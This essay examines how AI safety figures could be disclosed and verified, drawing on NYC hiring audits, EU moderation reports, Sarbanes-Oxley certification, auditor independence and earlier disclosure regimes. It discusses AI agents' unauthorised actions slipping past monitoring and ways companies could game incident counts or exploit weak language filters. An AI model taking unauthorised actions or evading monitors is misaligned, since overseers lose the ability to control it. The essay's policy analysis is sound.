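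Few employers published anything, though. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight doesn't have to publish anything, and outsiders can't see how an employer weighs them.

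The city did little to find out. The State Comptroller audited its enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When they tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

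Even a lawful audit may reveal little about the employer that posts it, because auditors can pool data from several companies that use the same tool. Suppose five employers with equal numbers of applicants each select 50% of men. Four also select 50% of women, but the fifth selects only 25% because it sets a higher cut-off for jobs that more women apply for. The pooled ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.9, and all five can post it, even though the fifth employer's own ratio is 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. Some audits that used test data instead of real applicants relied on randomly generated scores.

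### The people in no group

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme possibilities. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* known applicants in a group, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

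$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to this group and that the tool rejected them. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

DCWP's example mentions 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. If the other groups' rates stay the same, women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17, so the conclusion about women holds even in the worst case. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, and their ratio could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84, a range too wide to be useful. In the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption. The share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues made the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

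DCWP at least required auditors to publish the number of applicants whose demographic category was unknown. An AI developer that reports harmful replies by age group should likewise have to publish how many of its users have no known age. If 40% did, a low rate for teenagers would be weak evidence that teenagers were safe.

### Small groups and lucky groups

The ratio of 0.789 for Native American women is based on 17 people. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The 95% confidence interval for their selection rate runs from about 18% to 67%, so we can't tell from this example whether the tool treats them worse than anyone else.

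The formula makes this problem worse because it compares every group with the one that has the highest rate, which may be tiny. In DCWP's example of a scoring tool, one group consists of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of them scored above the median, so the group's rate of 75% ties for the highest. If the fourth had too, the rate would have been 100%, and the ratio of almost every other group would have dropped by about a quarter. A note on the legal news site JD Supra warned readers to treat ratios from such small samples cautiously.

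The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason, the number of applicants and the group's rate. In the example with 2,571 applicants, the auditor could therefore omit the only ratio below 0.8, which would be reasonable because that group has only 17 people. But in a sample of a million, a group of 19,000 also falls under 2%, and its rate would be very precise. A minimum number of people would be a better test than a minimum share. The exemption mostly removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the published ratios.

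Splitting a figure into many groups also produces differences by chance. If every applicant in 14 groups of ten has a 50% chance of selection, the tool will more likely than not select at least eight people from at least one group. A group with the expected five selections then has a ratio of 0.63 or less compared with the highest group, so the tool appears biased although it treats everyone alike. Similarly, if a developer tests each of the EU's 24 official languages for an unusually high error rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%.

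A regulator could ignore a language until it stood out in two successive periods, which would cut that chance to about 6%. This would delay any action by one period, so it would be a bad rule for severe harms. For small groups, a company could combine several periods until there were enough cases.

Combining breakdowns leaves even fewer incidents in each cell. With five risk domains, four levels of severity, three model versions, internal and external use, three levels of autonomy, 24 languages and four age groups, a full table would have 34,560 cells. If the developer had 300 incidents, at least 99% of the cells would be empty. It makes more sense to publish each breakdown separately and to choose a few combinations in advance, such as internal use by level of autonomy. Choosing them in advance also stops a company from trying many combinations and publishing only the flattering ones.

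### Moderation errors in 24 languages

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the common template they have had to use since July 2025. The template requires three measures, which can give very different impressions.

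Suppose people write 10,000 posts in Maltese and 100 of them break the rules. The software removes 50 posts, 40 of them correctly.

- *Accuracy*, the share of all posts that it treats correctly, is 99.3%.
- *Precision*, the share of its removals that are correct, is 80%.
- *Recall*, the share of rule-breaking posts that it removes, is 40%.

Accuracy looks excellent only because most posts are harmless. If 99% are harmless, software that removed nothing would be 99% accurate. An average across languages would also hide poor performance in Maltese, which is a tiny part of any large platform. If the software makes a million removals in English with 95% precision and 10,000 in Maltese with 60% precision, its overall precision is 94.7%.

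The regulation includes rules for cases that don't fit a single language. If a German video has English subtitles, a violation in the audio counts as German. If the violation is equally in both languages, it counts under both, and if it is only in the images, it counts under neither. A moderator who speaks three languages appears in three rows but only once in the total, so adding up the rows would count some moderators more than once. An AI rule would need similar provisions, such as for a user who writes to an agent in Polish while the agent reads websites in English.

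The instructions are less clear about recall. They ask for all three measures "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the posts that the software left up. To calculate it, a platform has to check a sample of those posts too, and the regulation lets each platform describe its own method. Two platforms could report the same recall for Maltese even if one had searched much harder for missed posts.

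The first reports to use the template covered July to December 2025 and were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of eight large social media platforms with 630 million records of individual moderation decisions that the same companies had sent to a public database. The common template made the reports easier to check, but all eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Some platforms' reports contradicted their database records because the companies used different procedures for each.

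Breakdowns help outsiders check a company's counting as well as find its risks. One of the clearest anomalies appeared in a breakdown by country, where YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even counting every business and foreign tourist, Trujillo and colleagues found only about 28.5 million potential users. Google's own report says that a country's figure should generally not exceed its population plus its active businesses. An excess this large would have been almost impossible to spot in a total for the whole EU.

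### What detail can give away

Detailed figures can harm the people they describe. Suppose a developer reports that 12 users wrote in Maltese about planning suicide, and that 11 of them were adults. Readers can tell that the twelfth was a child, and in a small country somebody might guess who. Leaving the child's row blank doesn't help, because anyone can subtract 11 from 12. The developer would have to merge the age groups or also withhold either the adult count or the total.

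A breakdown of agent work by research task and degree of autonomy would also show competitors which parts of its research a company had automated. A table of safeguard failures would help attackers. If a developer reports that its filter catches 95% of dangerous requests in English but only 60% in Welsh, attackers will know to translate their requests into Welsh. The regulator needs that figure at once, but publication could wait until the company has fixed the filter. The delay should have a fixed limit, say six months, so that the company can't withhold the figure indefinitely by leaving the filter unfixed.

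These dangers vary widely between breakdowns. A count of incidents by severity doesn't help attackers or identify users, so developers have little reason to keep it secret, except that it may embarrass them.

### Publish, file privately or share in tiers?

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, argues for publication. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. For instance, companies report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Partnership on AI warns that laws and voluntary commitments increasingly send information to recipients privately, which can't by itself create trust. It also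 maintains that companies hosting their own models can track how people use them without compromising privacy.

New York provides a more practical argument for publication. Academics, civil liberties researchers and state auditors found faults in documents that DCWP had the power to check but mostly hadn't. If employers had filed their audits only with DCWP, the academics could not have examined them. Publication lets many more people check the documents, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

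ARI prefers confidential filing for its quarterly reports on the automation of AI research. The government would protect the filings from freedom-of-information requests, could examine a company's internal records if a filing looked suspicious, and would publish a yearly report that combines all the companies' filings. Developers would publish summaries only for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. Companies would probably be franker in a confidential filing, especially as ARI's proposal would never penalise a truthful disclosure by itself. But confidential filing depends on a regulator that checks what it receives, rather than accepting it as DCWP did.

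A third approach is to give different recipients different amounts of detail. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments develop confidential reporting for figures such as subversion incidents and the distribution of compute, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. They would restrict some metrics to outside auditors or a few senior officials. Under the European documentation form, the AI Office can already see a model's training compute more precisely than national authorities can.

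Tiers are the best of the three options for frontier AI, provided that each restriction has a specific reason. The public could see each company's incidents by severity, risk domain, and internal or external use, along with the number of sessions or hours. The regulator would receive detection rates for particular kinds of attack and exact figures for research automation. Approved technical evaluators could also see the detection rates. Breakdowns by language and age could be public where the groups were large enough and any weakness had been fixed. But companies will describe embarrassing figures as dangerous to disclose, so the regulator rather than the companies should decide what stays confidential.

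### Twenty incidents at five companies

California has chosen a narrower form of publication. From 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of critical safety incidents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* stresses that California must first make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The law defines critical safety incidents so narrowly that the first summary may contain very few.

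Suppose five companies report 0, 0, 1, 1 and 18 incidents. The summary could correctly give a total of 20 and an average of 4 per company, though no company reported close to 4. The total and average would be the same if each company had reported exactly 4, but the state would then face an industry-wide problem instead of a problem at one company. The median also hides the outlier, because it would be 1 whether the last company reported 18 incidents or 180.

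The company's 18 incidents are very unlikely to be due to chance. If every company could expect 4 incidents a year and the incidents were independent, the probability that a given company would have 18 or more is less than one in a million. The difference between 0 and 1 incidents means almost nothing. The company might still be no more dangerous than the others. If it ran 90% of all agent sessions, 18 of the 20 incidents would be proportional to its share. It might also have the best monitoring, or have counted one coordinated event as 18 separate incidents. An official who can see the company's name and its reports can look into each of these explanations. The total of 20 alone would not show that most of the incidents came from one company.

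By listing the five counts in order, with the severity of the worst incident and each company's approximate number of sessions, California could reveal much more without naming any company. It is debatable whether such a list would still be "aggregated". With so few frontier developers, it also might not stay anonymous for long. The session numbers alone could identify the largest company. The four companies with 0 or 1 incidents would also have a good reason to publish their own counts, and once they had, readers could work out which company had reported 18.

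## Does an officer's signature make a figure reliable?

Most of the figures in the earlier sections come from records that only the company can see. The easiest way to discourage misreporting is to require a senior executive to sign for the figure, as the UK pay gap rules do. A signature gives the executive a personal reason to ask how staff produced the number. The strength of that reason depends on how the statement is worded and how likely someone is to discover that it is false.

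### What American executives sign

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, is the usual model for officer certification. Under section 302, as set out in the U.S. Code (2010), a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify every annual and quarterly report filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They state that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, omits nothing needed to keep it from being misleading, and fairly presents the company's finances.

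Few executives would sign a certification that wasn't limited to their own knowledge, because nobody can personally check every invoice in a large company. But with that limit alone, executives could reduce their risk by knowing less. Section 302 therefore adds duties concerning *internal controls*, the procedures a company uses to record and check its information. The officers certify that they are responsible for these controls, have designed them so that important information reaches the officers, and have evaluated them within the 90 days before the report. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

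The controls clause would matter a lot for AI incidents. The developer in the first section detects 30% of its agents' serious unauthorised actions and reports 3 per million sessions. Its chief executive could honestly sign that the figure was correct to her knowledge, because she knows only about the actions the monitoring caught. If she also had to certify that she had evaluated the monitoring in the past 90 days, she would have to find out how much it missed and tell the auditors.

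Section 906 requires a second statement and adds criminal penalties. Under the U.S. Code, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum is $5 million and 20 years. Prosecutors have to prove what the officer knew. HealthSouth's chief executive, the first to stand trial under the Act, was acquitted in 2005, although several of the hospital company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

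Section 304 is easier to enforce because it doesn't mention what the officers knew. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the two officers must repay any bonuses they received, and any profits they made from selling its shares, in the 12 months after it first published the faulty accounts. The text doesn't specify that the misconduct must be their own. A similar rule for AI figures should keep the misconduct condition, since developers will often need to correct incident counts for innocent reasons.

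### How a false certification came to light

Since 2018, New York has required signatures on cybersecurity, a subject closer to AI safety. Banks, insurers and other companies licensed by the New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) must certify every year that they comply with its cybersecurity rules.

NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) now requires a company's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security to certify by 15 April each year that the company materially complied during the previous year, or to acknowledge that it didn't. If they acknowledge a failure, they must list every section the company violated, describe how badly it did so, and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that the repairs are complete. A certification must rest on documents and data sufficient to demonstrate compliance, and the rule doesn't mention the signers'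 knowledge. The company has to keep these records for five years in case the department asks for them.

Healthplex, an insurance agent and claims adjuster, shows how such a certification can fail. In November 2021 one of its employees typed a password into a fake login page. Healthplex had moved to a new email system earlier that year but hadn't checked that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, worked for browser logins. The attacker could therefore read more than 100,000 emails, which contained Social Security numbers, health records and other data. Healthplex told NYDFS in April 2022, although the rules required it to do so within 72 hours.

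Healthplex certified its compliance every year from 2018 to 2021, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS fines licensee $2 million for lack of email retention policy* (2025). Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* lists the improper certifications as covering 2017 to 2021. In August 2025 the company agreed to pay $2 million and to let an outside firm audit its authentication.

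The certifications gave NYDFS another violation to penalise, but it was a phishing email that exposed the problem. Jones Day's *New York Department of Financial Services Imposes Penalty and Consent Order* (2021) describes an earlier case in which NYDFS found failures at a mortgage bank during a routine examination, even though the bank's head of information security had certified compliance. The bank paid $1.5 million, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Issues Second Enforcement Action Under Cyber Rules* (2021). In both cases the company paid the penalty, although Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification* warns that the person who signs a false certification could be personally liable.

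NYDFS can be strict about honest mistakes too. The insurer First Unum had installed multi-factor authentication before its second security incident, but had configured it wrongly. Linklaters' *NYDFS to Covered Entities Take Your Annual Certifications Seriously* reports that First Unum and an affiliate still had to pay $1.8 million, and presents the case as a sign that the department wants to be able to rely on certifications. That strictness encourages companies to check before they sign, but it would be harder to justify for an AI incident rate, which is partly an estimate.

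### The sworn statements of 2002

An SEC order from June 2002 provides some evidence on whether outsiders learn anything from an officer's signature. Two days after WorldCom revealed a huge accounting fraud, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. An officer who couldn't do so had to explain why, also under oath. The deadline for nearly 700 of the companies was 14 August. If investors learned something from the statements, share prices should have moved.

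Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), studied the companies with the August deadline and found no significant market reaction, whether or not they certified on time. Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied only the 42 bank holding companies under the order. In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2003), she found that their shares rose more than overall market movements would predict around the time they certified. The gains tended to be larger at banks whose finances were harder for outsiders to assess.

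Both results could be right. Investors can value a supermarket chain fairly well from its sales and its stores, but they can't inspect the loans that make up most of a bank, so they might learn more from a bank executive's oath. Investors might also have guessed which companies in the larger group would have trouble signing. Hirtle's result could also be partly due to chance, since 42 banks is a small sample and news about financial scandals was moving bank share prices that summer.

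Frontier developers are more like banks than supermarkets in this respect, because outsiders can see very little of how they use AI internally. A signature might therefore be more informative for them than for the average company. But investors can be wrong, so a rise in share price shows only that they believed the signers.

Evidence that signing makes people more honest is weaker than it once seemed. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people cheated less if they signed a form before filling it in rather than after. In its best-known experiment, car insurance customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which would raise their premiums. Several of the original researchers and two others couldn't replicate the effect in 2020. The following year, outside researchers showed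 that somebody had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper. Moving the signature line on an AI report is therefore unlikely to help. The case for requiring a signature has to rest on the penalty for signing a false figure and on the checking that signing prompts.

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have come closest to the Sarbanes-Oxley model. It would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state's attorney general. The statement had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including which materials they had reviewed and what testing supported their conclusion. It also had to assess the risk that following the company's safety protocol would not be enough to prevent severe harm.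 Under an earlier version, a false statement would have been perjury, but legislators removed that provision.

SB 53, which California passed the following year, doesn't require an officer's signature. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The company can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the transparency provisions of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are substantially identical to California's.

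The good-faith exception would probably protect a developer that reported 3 incidents per million after a sincere but poor attempt at monitoring, but not one that knew its monitoring had been off for a month and didn't disclose it. This distinction is sensible because companies that feared a penalty for every wrong estimate would publish as few as possible. However, the exception gives an executive little reason to find out how good the monitoring is. A duty to evaluate internal controls, like the one in section 302, would provide that reason.

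The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, has a narrower ban. It applies only to the transparency report that accompanies a new or substantially changed model, and only if the developer knowingly makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression. It doesn't cover incident reports or summaries of internal risk, although general federal law already makes it a crime to wilfully lie to a government agency about something material. The bill requires signatures from a developer's outside auditors and assessors, but not from its officers.

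The maximum penalty for breaking this ban on false statements is $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A developer in the bill's largest category has revenue of more than $5 billion over three years, so it takes in $1 million in a little over five hours at most. If a court accepted that the violation continued for as long as a false figure stayed online, 90 days might cost the developer up to $90 million. Otherwise the maximum would be $1 million, which is trivial for a company of that size.

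### Accurate and still misleading

An officer who signs a standard figure promises only that it is accurate under the rule, not that the rule measures risk. If the rule divides incidents by sessions, a company can split long sessions into short ones, report a lower rate and have its chief executive truthfully sign it. Similarly, an operator could certify an exact figure for California's count of crisis referrals without revealing whether its chatbot had harmed anyone.

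An officer's signature may not make a figure reliable. Lehman Brothers' chief executive and successive finance chiefs signed Sarbanes-Oxley certifications for the quarters in which Repo 105 transactions lowered the firm's reported leverage ratio. The court-appointed bankruptcy examiner concluded in 2010 that there was enough evidence to support claims against them for certifying misleading reports. But Lehman could argue that it had followed the accounting rules, and the government never charged any of the signers over the transactions.

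A better-worded statement would help somewhat. Section 302 covers omissions that make a report misleading, and the FRONTIER Act's language on false impressions could also cover a technically correct figure. A rule for AI figures could require the signer to state that she knows of no fact that would give a reasonable reader a materially different view of the risk. It could also require her to list the figure's main limits beside it, such as the estimated detection rate and any hours without monitoring. Lawyers would probably turn part of that list into boilerplate, but an executive who knew that only 30% of incidents were detected would have to disclose it.

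### Auditors, and who pays them

An outside auditor can test a figure that the signing officer only asserts. To check a rate of 3 serious actions per million sessions, the auditor could recalculate it from the logs and look for incidents in other records, such as customer complaints and security tickets. Reading sessions at random would be nearly useless, because a sample of 10,000 would contain an average of only 0.03 reported incidents. Planting test incidents would work much better. If the company claims to detect 90% of incidents and its monitoring finds only 60 of 100 planted ones, the claim is almost certainly wrong.

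The annual audits that Illinois plans to require from 2028 check whether a developer complies with the law and its own framework, so an auditor needn't test a statistic unless the framework promises one. Bullock writes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. A company that promises little can pass this kind of audit more easily than a competitor with a detailed framework.

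Illinois requires auditors to be competent and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Bullock notes that the law gives no agency explicit power to define these terms. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, with only the possibility of a later lawsuit to discourage them from giving approval without proper scrutiny.

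The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this conflict of interest. A developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. Anthropic has proposed the same rule about fees in its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Such rules prevent a company from buying a favourable report, but the auditor still has an incentive to please the company because a harsh report may lose it next year's contract.

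An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this incentive can matter a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the changes were introduced together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The effect might also differ for AI companies, because judging their controls is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney.

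A regulator could do the same for AI by collecting fees from all developers and assigning the auditors itself. Newsom's expert panel has suggested something similar for evaluations. The FRONTIER Act goes part of the way for the largest developers. They would still hire their own licensed verification organisation, but it would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress an unwelcome draft. The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the organisation had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill would protect these organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct, so almost all the pressure on them would come from the licensing authority.

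California's new register of AI auditors, created by AB 1405, should make it easier to find out who does this work, but being listed doesn't make an auditor competent or independent. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Few people have the necessary expertise, and they move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. One person who wrote or advised on that report now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at the California office that receives incident reports from both.

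### Evaluators on the inside

A yearly audit gives a company time to tidy up beforehand. An *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works inside the company for months with access to its systems and staff, could watch how employees classify incidents as they happen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

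An embedded evaluator would be most useful for standard figures when decisions leave no clear trace in the logs, such as a manager calling something a "test artefact" so that it wouldn't count as an incident. The evaluator could also notice that monitoring was off, which a year-end review might miss. But someone who shares an office with the staff for a year may come to see things as they do. The company may also control which meetings the evaluator attends and what they can publish. If the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it. An evaluator should therefore have a fixed term, a right to report directly to a regulator, and a duty to publish a list of any access the company refused.

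Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those are also main elements of the Sarbanes-Oxley system, but the accord has no legal force. President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that announced an audit and never held one might face a case for deceiving consumers. The accord may still be useful if the companies set up the committees and keep records, because a later law could build on them.

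### Employees who know the figure is wrong

Employees often find out about a false figure before any auditor does. At an AI developer, an engineer told to reclassify 40 incidents would know immediately that the incident count was false. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

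SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An analyst who compiles usage statistics might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect an analyst who reported that the company had broken the law.

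The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers. An earlier draft from the same negotiations had one, but it protected only people who reported violations of federal law. Bullock calls the lack of effective protection a serious defect, because legal work on frontier AI could endanger the public. He prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also cover employees who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger.

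Suppose a company correctly reports 3 incidents per million sessions and its chief executive signs the report, but an engineer knows that the monitoring doesn't cover the company's most powerful internal agents. If the rule doesn't require the company to disclose that gap, the engineer may have no violation to report. To be protected, she would need a law that covers reports of danger even when the figure is accurate.

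## Did compulsory figures inform anyone in other industries?

Governments have long made companies, hospitals and factories publish figures about themselves. Researchers who have studied the results disagree about how often such rules achieve anything.

### Two views of compulsory disclosure

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil compared 18 disclosure policies, including restaurant grades, food labels and company accounts. They started as sceptics but concluded that some policies clearly worked, while others were costly failures. They argue that a figure works only if people notice it and choose differently, and the company then notices the change and responds in a way that serves the policy's aim.

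Disclosure often fails at the first step because the people it is meant to inform don't use the information. People use new information only if it helps them get something they want, reaches them when and where they make decisions, and makes sense to them. American employers, for example, must give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained. Even those who understood the danger often found it daunting to change jobs or to persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

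Ben-Shahar and Schneider, two law professors, think that mandated disclosure normally fails. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they searched the laws of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that require disclosure. They then reviewed research on whether such laws work, using loan terms, medical consent and the small print of contracts as their main examples. Success requires legislators to pick the right information, companies to present it properly, and ordinary people to read it, understand it and apply it to a decision they may never have faced before. They consider all of this so unlikely to happen that better drafting won't help. Ben-Shahar's *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". One harm is that a disclosure law can take the place of a better law.

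The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of examples. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly discuss forms that experts give to novices, and they don't claim that information never helps anyone. An official who reads the same table from the same five companies every quarter is not a novice. But legislators can still choose the wrong figure, and companies can still distort it, whoever reads it.

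### The pay gap narrowed, but women's pay didn't rise

The UK gender pay gap rules apply only to employers with at least 250 staff, so economists could compare firms just above that size with firms just below it. Blundell, Duchini and colleagues did this in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (2024), using payroll data from 2013 to 2021 on about 25,000 people at firms with 200 to 300 employees. Before the first reports, women at the larger firms earned about 16% less per hour than men. The rules narrowed the gap by about 3 percentage points, or 19%.

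The reduction came from men's pay, which fell by 2.9% in real terms relative to men's pay at the smaller firms. Women's pay showed no significant change. Men's pay grew more slowly, through smaller bonuses and fewer promotions, but wasn't cut. *Wage responses to gender pay gap reporting requirements* (Blundell, 2021) had reported a similar result for full-time workers, but the later paper merges that study with another team's, so it isn't independent confirmation. The estimates also follow people who stayed in the same job. When the economists included the effects of people joining and leaving, the narrowing was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

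The pay gap rules did inform some people, including employers. In a survey of 855 firms before the rules, only a third had ever calculated their pay gap and 3% had published it. Workers seem to care about the results too. In Blundell's survey of 1,840 workers, women said they would accept 4.9% less pay, on average, to avoid the employer with the widest gap in their industry, while men were indifferent. These choices were hypothetical, but Blundell and colleagues also found that firms with wider gaps did worse in public surveys of their reputation, and that firms that had spent more on advertising narrowed their gaps the most.

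Somebody who read only the published figures would have missed the effect, because the average of the firms' median gaps was 12% in the first year and stayed between 12% and 13% afterwards. The economists could detect a change because they had confidential payroll records and a comparison group of slightly smaller firms. A statistician also estimated that 10–15% of employers made errors in their first reports, and the enforcement body checked that employers had filed but did not check the accuracy of their figures.

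### When a careful driver makes the car look worse

Companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report every *disengagement*, when the car stopped driving itself and the test driver took over. Journalists divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and ranked the companies by the result. For 2020, Waymo reported about 30,000 miles per disengagement and Cruise about 28,500.

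The ranking meant little because companies counted disengagements differently. Apple's figures for 2018 came to about one disengagement per mile, among the worst of any company. During that year Apple switched to counting only "important" disengagements, and by that measure its cars went about 2,000 miles between them. Companies also chose their own roads, and a car needs much less help on a quiet suburban street than in central San Francisco.

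The count also discouraged caution, because a test driver who took over at the first sign of trouble added a disengagement that might have been avoided by waiting to see whether the car would cope. It also covered only tests with a driver. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's disengagement figures had been good, but they didn't measure how its cars would behave after a collision.

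California replaced the measure in April 2026, a decade after the first reports. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the new regulations the most significant update since 2018. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies had been overreporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. A takeover now counts only if the driver is responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that companies must also report immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled.

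The new definition should remove a lot of noise, but the company will usually be the first to decide whether a takeover followed a system failure. A takeover might not count if the car misjudged a cyclist while all its parts worked as designed. Collisions and hard braking are better measures because they leave a physical record that the company can't easily reinterpret.

### A letter in the restaurant window

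Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed a letter grade near the entrance. County health inspectors score each restaurant out of 100, and 90 or more earns an A. Fung and colleagues consider this close to an ideal design. Diners understand letter grades from school, and they see them when choosing where to eat.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose after restaurant grades appeared and that diners began to respond to differences in hygiene. They also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. This result made the grades the standard example of successful disclosure.

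The evidence that Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades kept people out of hospital is now weak. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the original analysis with better data and found the same fall in foodborne illness in other southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit the region shortly before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner.

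Grades can also lose their meaning. In a 2012 study of restaurant inspections, Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. Diners there learn almost nothing from the grade, even though it is easy to read and comes from an outside inspector.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. Both states adjusted the rates for risk because some surgeons treat sicker patients than others. New York's adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

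Some of that improvement came from changes in record-keeping. A death counted less against a surgeon if the patient's file listed more risk factors, so hospitals had a reason to list them. Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that the recorded share of New York's bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years, which is far too fast to reflect a real change in health.

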